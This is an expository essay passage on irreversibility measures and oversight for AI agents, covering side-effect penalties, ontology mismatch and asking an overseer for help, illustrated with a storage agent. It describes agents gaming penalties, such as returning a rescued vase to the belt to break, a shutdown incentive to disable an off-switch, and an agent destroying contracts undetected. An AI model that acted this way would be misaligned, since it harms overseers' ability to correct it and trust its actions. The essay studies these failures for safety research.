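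Research on video models also uses the word "reversibility", but with a different meaning. Some of these models compare two frames, x and y, and calculate a code f(x, y) for the change between them. Their "reversibility error" is low when the code for going from y to x is the negative of the code for going from x to y. *Algebraic Consistency Alone Does Not Certify Temporal Structure in Latent Action Models* (2026) proves that the form of the code alone can make this error low. If f(x, y) = g(y) − g(x), the error is zero for every pair of frames, even frames from unrelated videos. It would be zero for frames of a glass before and after it shatters, even though shattering is irreversible.

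The storage company could try to fill the gap with labels from restoration trials on copied disks. The useful test, following Roger and colleagues' design, would compare plans that leave identical folder listings but differ in whether engineers can restore the files. A probe that had learned only what the head of IT would infer from the listing would score 0.5, no better than chance.

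## Defining irreversibility without the overseer's categories

A probe for reversibility would still depend on somebody's labels. A different proposal does not use the overseer's concepts. The agent works out which situations it could still bring about after a plan, or which goals it could still achieve, and treats a large reduction in either as a warning, rather than checking whether the plan deletes a file or sends money. It can make this comparison inside its own world model, whatever concepts that model contains, so such a criterion appears to need no c.

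A state here is a snapshot of the world at one moment, written x, y or b. The symbols s and s′ each stand for a whole course of events.

### A sequence of actions that leads back

Automatic planning programs use the simplest version. In classical planning, a state is a set of facts, and an action adds some facts and removes others. An action is reversible, in the definition that Kang and colleagues build on, if some sequence of actions restores the earlier state. Let a(x) be the state that results from taking action a in state x. Then a is reversible in x if there are actions a₁, …, aₙ such that

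aₙ(… a₁(a(x)) …) = x

Whether an action is reversible can depend on the state x in which it is taken. The storage agent can undo moving a folder to another disk only if the first disk still has room. Planning researchers therefore specify the states in which an action has to be reversible. They also distinguish between one undo sequence that works for all of those states and a different sequence for each.

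Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) extend these definitions from single actions to action schemas, which are templates such as "move any folder to any disk". Some of the resulting questions are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case. It may therefore be impossible to prove once and for all that a tool is reversible.

The planning definition is also binary, so it treats an agent that breaks one vase the same as an agent that breaks a hundred.

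### Counting what an action puts out of reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a measure that depends on the size of the loss. It starts from how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

π is a policy, or rule for choosing actions, and N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y when following π. E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has an R of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has an R of 0. With γ = 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

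Relative reachability compares the current state x with a baseline state b, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. With n possible states in total, the measure is

d(x; b) = (1/n) Σ max(R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0), summed over all states y

This is the average loss of reachability. Krakovna and colleagues multiply it by a constant and subtract the result from the agent's reward. An overseer could also require the agent to ask whenever d exceeds some threshold.

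One of their examples has two vases and therefore four states. With γ = 1, breaking the first vase makes two states unreachable (both vases intact, and only the second broken), so d = 1/2. Breaking both gives d = 3/4. With more vases, breaking k of them gives d = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so the first vase accounts for half of the maximum and the tenth for less than a thousandth. An overseer who cares equally about every vase would need a different scale.

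The baseline matters too, as Krakovna and colleagues showed in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because eating sushi is irreversible. A storage agent with this baseline might stop a colleague from emptying the recycle bin.

In another grid world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt before it falls off the end. When the baseline b was the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, several versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step removed both problems. With this baseline, relative reachability also led the agent to push a box aside instead of into a corner. A penalty based only on whether the agent could return to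 the baseline failed there with every choice of b.

These experiments were proofs of concept. The agent computed reachability between all pairs of states and used a perfect simulator to find out what would happen if it did nothing. Doing nothing can also be a bad standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

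### Keeping other goals achievable

Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent could still achieve instead of where it could still go. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. Let Qᵢ(x, a) be the most reward for auxiliary goal i that the agent could collect if it took action a in state x and then devoted itself to that goal, with later rewards discounted. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

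penalty(x, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(x, a) − Qᵢ(x, ∅)|, summed over the auxiliary goals

adjusted reward = r(x, a) − λ · penalty(x, a) / Σ Qᵢ(x, ∅)

Here r is the task reward and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Dividing by the second sum makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses. An agent that is about to be shut down could greatly improve its prospects for almost any goal by disabling its off-switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

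Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds. The possible side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet. The full method achieved the best outcome in all five worlds, an earlier form of relative reachability in three, and an ordinary agent in two. They expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used the same baseline and penalized gains.

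Each auxiliary goal assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state, and as few as five of these goals were enough. Turner and colleagues conclude that the ability to achieve one goal usually rises and falls with the ability to achieve others, so an agent that preserves its ability to achieve arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to achieve the goal its designers intended.

### Learning what can be undone

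Most worlds have too many states for these exact calculations, so other researchers have trained agents to estimate reversibility from experience. In *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), an agent learns one policy for its task and another for returning to the start. Before each action, it checks Q_reset(x, a), a learned estimate of how well the return policy would do afterwards. If the return policy gets a reward of 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, this value is the estimated probability of getting back. When the value falls below a threshold, the agent abandons the action and returns to the start.

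In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. When a simulated robot arm learned to push a puck, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. A simulated robot running on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as with ordinary training and earned more reward.

Eysenbach and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Such a visit is acceptable in a simulator or on a copied disk, but not when the agent is working on the only copy. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad.

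In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) estimate irreversibility from the order of events. If a glass is always whole first and broken later, breaking it is probably irreversible. They train a network to predict which of two shuffled observations from the same run came first, so nobody has to label the data.

Let ψ(y, x) be the probability that x comes later than y in a run that contains both. The estimated reversibility of action a in state x is the average of ψ(y, x) over the states y that the action can lead to. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

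estimate(x, a) ≥ ½ · P(the agent returns to x after taking a)

An estimate of 0.02 therefore means that the agent returns at most 4% of the time. This probability depends on the agent's behavior, though, and an agent that rarely returns might still be able to do so. A further result covers agents that try every action with a probability of at least ρ. If an action can be undone in K steps, its estimate is at least ρᴷ/2.

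This guarantee quickly becomes useless. The paper shows a push in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, that takes at least 17 moves to undo. For an agent with ρ = 0.05, the guarantee is only that the estimate is above about 4 × 10⁻²³, which is too low to distinguish a push that takes many moves to undo from one that can't be undone. In practice the network did much better than the guarantee, and its estimates in Sokoban closely matched the truth.

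Grinsztajn and colleagues also used the estimates to reject actions. They tested this in a grid world where walking on grass permanently spoils it. After learning about reversibility from the records of a randomly moving agent, their agent learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on the grass. In another test, a program kept a pole balanced on a cart almost indefinitely by choosing moves at random and rejecting those with low estimates. Two standard learning methods balanced the pole for at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

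*Learning to Undo* (2025) argues that this approach has two weaknesses: the network compares only observations within a fixed window of time, so it misses longer ways back, and a single threshold for all situations needs retuning in each new environment. The paper replaces the network with a running estimate of how often the agent returns within a chosen number of steps, and adds an explicit rollback. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) also trains a reversibility classifier, but uses it to detect when an agent is already in an irreversible state.

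### When two states count as the same

Each of these definitions depends on a decision about which states are the same. The planning formula contains an equals sign, and the reachability formula requires a test for whether the agent has arrived at y. If an agent knocks a vase off a table, sweeps up the pieces, and puts an identical vase in its place, whether it has restored the original state depends on that decision.

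| What a state records | Is the earlier state restored? | Consequence for a flag |
|---|---|---|
| "A vase is on the table" | Yes | The agent needn't ask |
| Which vase is on the table | No | The agent must ask |
| The exact position of every particle | No | The agent must ask before nearly everything |

A hotel manager might accept the first description, while someone who inherited the vase from their grandmother would insist on the second. Nobody can use the third as a rule, because even lifting the vase and putting it back disturbs dust and warms the air in ways no one can exactly reverse. The physical events are the same in all three rows, so physics alone can't determine which row is right.

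Krakovna and colleagues offer a softer version for worlds in which the agent can rarely return to exactly the same state. They introduce a distance δ between states and give the agent partial credit for getting close. With no discounting, if z is the nearest state to y that the agent can reach and stay in, the reachability of y is

e^(−δ(z, y))

If δ = 0, the two states count as the same and reachability is 1. If δ is infinite, reachability is 0. A replacement vase at a distance of 0.1 from the original would give a reachability of about 0.90.

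This turns the decision about sameness into a choice of δ, which can be just as hard. Suppose the storage company measures distance by the number of bytes that differ. A contract whose price has changed from £10,000 to £90,000 could be one byte away from the original, while a fresh scan of the same signed page could be millions of bytes away, even though a lawyer would consider the scan closer to the original.

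Engineers can decide what counts as restoration for familiar software. Waghmare and Sufi did so before testing undo commands. For Git, they compared the files, the staged changes, the current position in the history and any record of an unfinished merge, but not Git's internal log of earlier positions or its timestamps. For SQLite, they compared tables and rows but not the layout of the database file on disk. These are sensible human judgements about what users of Git and SQLite care about.

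The learned methods contain similar choices. Eysenbach and colleagues wrote the reward for returning to the start by hand. In the puck task, the reward depended on the puck's distance from its starting place, so a scratch on the table would not have affected it. They note that a real robot would have to decide from noisy sensors whether it was back where it began, and joke that if nobody can tell the two states apart, the robot has left no trace. By that standard, if the storage company's agent senses only the folder listing, it can destroy the contracts, keep their names, and leave no trace.

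### Can the agent use its own terms?

A supporter of these measures can reply that nobody has to make such choices. The agent already describes states in order to make predictions, and the experiments with random goals suggest that designers needn't know what matters. The agent could therefore calculate the whole measure in its own terms.

The calculation is possible, but it may miss losses an overseer cares about. Suppose the storage agent's model records whether each block is in use, what it costs and how often programs read it. The agent can release a block today and reserve it again next week, which restores the recorded state. The release is therefore reversible under the planning definition, and undiscounted relative reachability gives it a score of zero. Auxiliary goals defined on this model can't capture the loss of the contracts, because the model doesn't distinguish a block that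 holds a contract from one that holds rubbish. Predicting the order of events doesn't help either, because blocks go in and out of use every day.

A more detailed model has the opposite problem. If the agent's states include the contents of every block, overwriting the contracts becomes irreversible, but so does overwriting the leftovers of an old software update. Suppose both occupy the same number of blocks and the agent's model treats them alike in every other respect. Swapping their labels would then not change the calculation, so relative reachability has to give both losses the same score. No threshold on that score can make the agent ask before overwriting the contracts and still let it clear the leftovers without asking.

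Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and suggest weighting each state, with weights the agent could learn from human feedback. These weights would break the tie. But to give more weight to states in which the contracts survive, someone has to find those states in the agent's model or train the agent to recognize them, which is the same problem as finding c.

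Random goals don't avoid this difficulty, even though they succeeded in Turner and colleagues' grid worlds. A state in those worlds consisted of little more than the positions of a few objects, such as the agent, a crate or a person. The designers had already left out dust and air currents, so a random goal was almost certain to depend on something that mattered. A random goal over the contents of a million blocks would mostly concern blocks nobody cares about. Turner and colleagues themselves suggest using a small set of goals somewhat related to the agent's work when the agent can observe only part of its world.

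That suggestion could help the storage company. The company could first train the agent to fetch any document a lawyer asks for, then use fetching as an auxiliary goal. Releasing a contract's blocks, discarding its encryption key and letting the lease on its disk run out would all make fetching harder, so the penalty would cover all three without a list of ways to delete a file. The agent could use whatever concepts it liked, as long as it made accurate predictions about fetching documents. Those predictions would be easier to learn if its model already contained something close to a natural latent for whether a document is readable.

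But the goal protects only what the company thought of including. Emailing the usage figures to a rival supplier doesn't make documents harder to fetch, so the company would need another goal for confidentiality, and it would need a way to tell whether a secret had leaked to train the agent on that goal. The goal also depends on what the agent can fetch with its own access. The agent may therefore count documents as lost when the head of IT can restore them from the only surviving backup, a tape in her safe, or as safe when the only copy is in an account that she can't reach and that closes when the agent's contract ends.

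Better calibration still requires such judgements. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation from Q-values to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent runs to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The guarantee is useful only if the calibration is based on a sound judgement of which outcomes are undesirable, and a reviewer who looks at the folder listing would approve the loss of the contracts.

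These definitions remove the need to list every kind of irreversible action, so the head of IT no longer has to say what counts as deleting a file. With a detailed enough model, they could also catch the compressed photographs that her rule missed. But they move the mismatch into the description of states and the choice of what to protect. For example, someone still has to say what it means for the company to have its contracts back.

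## Asking when the translation is in doubt

Suppose the head of IT decides that having the contracts back means being able to open and read every page. The developers may still have several translations of the agent's model that fit everything she has labelled, and no way to tell which is correct. The agent could keep all of them and ask her when they give different answers.

### Two rules for several candidates

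Call the candidate translations c₁, …, cₖ, and give each a weight wᵢ, the probability that it is the correct one. The criterion F now gives one answer per candidate, so the agent needs a rule for combining the answers:

Weighted rule: ask if Σ wᵢ F(cᵢ(s′)) ≥ t

Cautious rule: ask if F(cᵢ(s′)) = 1 for any candidate with wᵢ ≥ ε

In the plan with the blocks, the agent might have these three candidates:

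| Candidate | When it counts a file as existing | Weight | Flags the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | Its name is in the folder | 0.7 | No |
| c₂ | Its name is in the folder and its listed size is unchanged | 0.2 | No |
| c₃ | Its blocks still hold its contents | 0.1 | Yes |

The weighted sum is 0.1, so the weighted rule with t = 0.5 allows the plan. The cautious rule with ε = 0.05 makes the agent ask. The cautious rule would also have stopped De Blanc's agent at the corridor location that scored 0.496.

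Lowering t would fix this example. If a question costs the company £200 in delay and losing the contracts would cost £100,000, a question that prevents the loss is worth asking whenever the probability of loss is above 0.2%. The better argument for the cautious rule is that the weights are hard to trust. All three candidates agree with the overseer's labels, so we can't tell from the labels whether c₁ should have a weight of 0.7 or 0.07. The weights have to come from something else, such as a preference for short translations, which may favour the wrong candidate. The cautious rule only requires the correct candidate's weight to be at least ε.

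But ε can also cause a problem. If the developers replace c₃ with ten slight variants that weigh 0.01 each, the cautious rule ignores all ten, although the weighted sum is still 0.1. The agent could instead collect candidates from the heaviest down until their total weight passes 95%, and ask if any of them flags the plan. Six of the ten variants would then count.

### Planning for the worst case

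Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use this way of collecting candidates for world models. Their idealized agent starts with a weight for each of a possibly infinite list of models and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the world. At each step it keeps the most probable models until their total weight exceeds β, then follows the policy π with the best worst case:

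maximize over π: min V(π, ν), taken over the models ν it has kept

V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π, on a scale from 0 to 1, if model ν is true. If releasing the blocks scores 0.9 under two models and 0 under a third, while moving them to a cheaper disk scores 0.6 under all three, the agent moves them.

Because pessimism discourages trying anything new, the agent can also defer to a mentor, who then chooses the action. To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor, according to their weights, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It defers if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its best worst-case value is zero.

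Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. They also prove a safety result about any event E that has never happened and that a program within certain limits of time and memory can recognize. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, unless the mentor chooses the action, is at least

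1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the starting weight of the true world model μ. The proof uses an altered model, μ_E, which matches μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The number c_E is the weight of μ_E divided by the weight of μ. Until E happens, every observation fits μ_E as well as it fits μ, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably always keep μ_E. Under μ_E, causing E is worth nothing, so the agent does something else or defers.

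Nobody has to describe E to the agent, which is attractive to an overseer with a translation problem. For example, E could be "the agent releases a block that holds the only copy of a contract". The agent would avoid E without a translation of "contract", as long as a suitable program could recognize E from the history of actions and observations.

The required pessimism may be extreme. If c_E · w(μ) is one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs β to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a period of mentor-led actions could make w(μ) quite large; this wouldn't raise c_E, however, because μ and μ_E make the same predictions until E happens. An agent with β this high would also keep altered models for many harmless events, such as archiving a folder on 29 February for the first time. And the guarantee lapses for any event that has already occurred. If someone once destroyed a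 contract by releasing its blocks, only a narrower event, such as losing the 2019 contracts, would still be unprecedented.

The most important assumption is that the true model is among the candidates. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption fairly safe by including every world model that a computer could simulate, but the agent then becomes intractable to compute. The safety result also assumes that the candidates include the altered models, and the performance results assume that the agent's models of the mentor include the mentor's real policy. The performance results give no deadline by which the agent will do well or stop asking.

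Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, explain why some outside help is necessary. If one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, an agent with no prior knowledge can't tell which is which, and trying either could leave it stuck with the low reward. When the agent can ask a mentor, both the number of questions and the shortfall from the mentor's reward grow more slowly than time under their algorithm.

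They replace the assumption about candidate models with one about similarity. The agent has a measure of distance between situations and applies what it learns in one situation to nearby ones. For the storage agent, a distance based on price, size and how often data is read would place the contracts close to the leftovers from old updates. The agent would then treat releasing the contracts as familiar and wouldn't ask, so the choice of distance would reintroduce the ontology mismatch.

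The bound also weakens quickly as situations gain dimensions. With n dimensions and T steps, the total shortfall grows like T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). For n = 10, ignoring constants, a million steps reduce the average shortfall per step by only about half. The problem is even harder without a mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can abstain but cannot ask, and proves that if every input is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot safely find out where acting would help.

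### If the correct translation is missing

To extend Cohen and Hutter's guarantee to translations, the agent would have to keep pairs of a world model and a translation, including the correct pair with enough weight. Flagging alone requires only that whenever the correct c flags a plan, at least one candidate the agent has kept flags it too. Every candidate could be wrong somewhere, provided they never all miss the same loss. But the overseer can check this condition only on plans she can label.

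In the earlier example with five yes-or-no features, 4,096 reporters fitted the overseer's labels, and for each unlabelled combination, exactly half of them output "lost". An agent that included every possible translation, as Cohen and Hutter do with world models, would keep all 4,096, and under the cautious rule it would ask about every combination she hadn't labelled. To ask less, it has to discard some candidates, and it may discard the correct one.

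Evidence also helps less with translations. Cohen and Hutter prove that the world models their agent keeps all come to predict its observations correctly. But c₁ and c₃ can share one world model and so predict the same bills and folder listings, which leaves only the overseer's labels to separate them. If she checks only the listing, her labels will favour c₁ until the weight of c₃ is negligible, and then even the cautious rule allows the contracts to be lost.

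In some cases, such as that of the agent with no concept of payment, there is no correct translation to include.

### The cost of asking too often

As a toy calculation, suppose each of k candidate translations wrongly flags 2% of reversible actions, independently of the others. The cautious rule then stops a fraction 1 − 0.98ᵏ of reversible actions.

| Candidates (k) | Reversible actions stopped | Needless questions per 200 reversible actions |
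|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4 |
| 3 | 6% | 12 |
| 10 | 18% | 37 |
| 50 | 64% | 127 |

In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after answering 50 requests. With 50 candidates, the head of IT would receive her 50th needless question after about 80 actions. If the cautious rule then flagged the plan that destroys the contracts, she might approve it out of habit.

If the candidates' errors overlap completely, the rule stops only 2% of reversible actions, however many candidates there are. But candidates that raise the same false alarms may well miss the same losses too, and then keeping more of them achieves little. The cautious rule is most useful with a few candidates that make different errors.

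The experiment by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian gives a rough idea of how much caution reduces usability in practice. Their outside check stopped about nine in ten hazardous runs and scored 75% to 92% for usability on the scenarios where the agent had authorization to proceed, though there were only 24 of these. The researchers regard the balance between safety and usability as adjustable. They also criticize common benchmarks for giving agents no credit for a justified pause. Some graders of web agents, for instance, give a zero both to an agent that holds back and to one that gives away a user's credit card details. Developers who train for such scores will tend to train their agents not to ask.

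### Detecting ambiguous cases

An agent can avoid weighing candidate translations if it is given a deliberately narrow concept of "recoverable", one that covers only plans very similar to those whose files engineers have already restored. It would ask about everything else, so most of its errors should be questions about plans that were in fact recoverable. A concept that counts nothing as recoverable is safe, but it makes the agent ask about every plan.

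Another approach is to look for cases where the labels don't settle whether the concept applies. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trains several classifiers that fit the same labelled data but give different answers on new, unlabelled data. A person then supplies a few more labels to choose among the classifiers. An overseer could also use disagreement among the classifiers to flag unclear cases.

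In one such test, every training picture combines a handwritten 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck, so a classifier could learn either the digit or the vehicle. The storage company has the same problem when every file whose name is in the folder also has its contents intact. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that two of these methods depended heavily on how often the cues coincided in the unlabelled data. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when that proportion didn't suit the method. Allowing more than two hypotheses didn't meaningfully improve the results. Benoit and colleagues also point out that a person can't choose the right hypothesis if the training never found it, which is the same problem as the missing translation.

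Stuart Armstrong and others call the wider task concept extrapolation. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues define it in *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) as safely extending a concept from a narrow training context to a more general one. They intend it as a remedy for "model splintering", in which features and concepts shift as the world changes.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) formalises the task as recovering the intended concept when several human concepts agree on every labelled case but differ on some unlabelled ones. Its method, ACE, trains a group of classifiers on the labels, finds the unlabelled cases on which they already disagree most, and trains them to disagree more confidently on those cases only. The user has to supply a minimum for the "mix rate", the share of unlabelled cases on which the concepts differ.

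Across six datasets, a version of ACE that assumed a mix rate of at least 10% outperformed the other methods when the true rate was 10%. A version that assumed at least 50% did best at 50% and above but poorly below that. If only one storage plan in 10,000 keeps a file's name and destroys its contents, the mix rate is 0.01%, a thousandth of the lowest rate tested. A method set to expect 10% would have to create disagreements about plans on which the concepts agree, producing false flags.

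ACE also did about as well as existing methods on Roger and colleagues' tampering benchmark, without using the untrusted measurements. This result is more encouraging because a reporter whose answers simply follow the measurements can't pass that test.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied ACE to an agent playing CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere. The ACE agent explored 50 of these new levels without receiving rewards and produced both goals as hypotheses. One version then maximized the average of the two. In another, a person chose the correct hypothesis by comparing two pictures, one for each.

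| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose | 71.70% |

One answer from a person therefore made a substantial difference, though the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The choice was easy because anyone can recognize a coin in a picture. If the storage agent showed the head of IT two identical folder listings, she would have no basis for choosing between them. Exploring is also harmless in a game, whereas the storage agent can't explore by releasing blocks that hold the only copy of some data.

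### Would a reliable method prove too much?

One argument is that a dependable automatic method for extending human concepts would be suspiciously powerful. Suppose the method learns to answer "Are the contracts still there?" from a limited set of easy cases that people can label perfectly. Suppose also that it is guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no", and to answer "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

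Every new "yes" must be correct, so people can add it to the labelled data and run the method again to get another correct "yes", and so on. If developers can always find a predictor whose computations are useful for the enlarged set, this process can stop only when the method answers every case correctly, even though people started with only a finite set of easy labels.

This is suspicious because unusual cases often depend on what people want. Suppose an operation turned a pet dog into its exact mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. To tell that the change matters for "healthy dog" but not for "diamond in the vault", a method seems to need knowledge of what people value in dogs and diamonds. The easy labels recorded only plain facts,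 so it is unclear where the method would get that knowledge. If the argument is right, no automatic method that learns only from easy cases can have both guarantees. The argument is not a proof, and nobody has shown that the repeated process would reach the final oracle.

One reply is that the method could return "ambiguous" for puzzling outcomes, so that a planner could avoid them and look for ones in which the diamond is clearly safe. The argument's defenders answer that recognizing ambiguous cases also requires knowledge of human values, since moving or rotating a dog is harmless but turning it into its mirror image is not. But many cases may have unambiguous answers even though people can't observe enough to label them. A method could handle those and return "ambiguous" for the rest, without settling what counts as a healthy dog.

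A second reply is that the assumption that a useful predictor is always available becomes much stronger as the set grows to include cases whose meaning is disputed. If the assumption fails for those cases, the process stops early, and a method that extends a concept modestly remains possible. This seems to be the better reply, and a flag requires only modest extension. When the method answers "no" too often, the result is an extra question. The overseer also doesn't need to feed the method's answers back into its training, which would be risky anyway. If each round had a 1% chance of adding a false "yes", there would be a 63% chance of at least one after 100 rounds.

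### A query in concepts the overseer lacks

Suppose the cautious rule works and the agent asks, "May I release 40,000 blocks with a read probability below 0.1%?" The head of IT can't judge this request. She could refuse everything she doesn't understand, which would keep the contracts safe but give up much of what the agent could do for her.

The agent can ask a better question by showing her where the candidate translations differ, since each one turns the plan into a state in her own ontology. It can tell her, "Under two translations, every file is intact. Under the third, the 2019 contracts will no longer open." She doesn't need to understand blocks to see what is at stake. She still can't tell which translation is right, but an engineer can release the same blocks on a copied disk and try to open the contracts. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend this kind of bounded check. In their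 scheme, an agent states what it can't confirm, runs one limited test, and hands the matter over if the test doesn't settle it.

When no test is possible, she can ask for a plan that is harmless under every candidate translation, such as moving the blocks to a cheaper disk. If she lets the original plan go ahead, the developers shouldn't record her approval as a label saying that the files are recoverable. She may have approved the plan without knowing whether they are, and a mistaken label would reduce the weight of the only translation under which the files would be lost.

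The head of IT could also say what she would do herself. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the mentor chooses an action instead of reviewing the agent's proposal. They warn that a mentor may not recognize that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even when the sequence is too complicated for the mentor ever to stumble into alone. The head of IT might approve the release of 40,000 blocks, but if the agent asked how she would cut the storage bill, she would probably archive some old folders and check that they opened.
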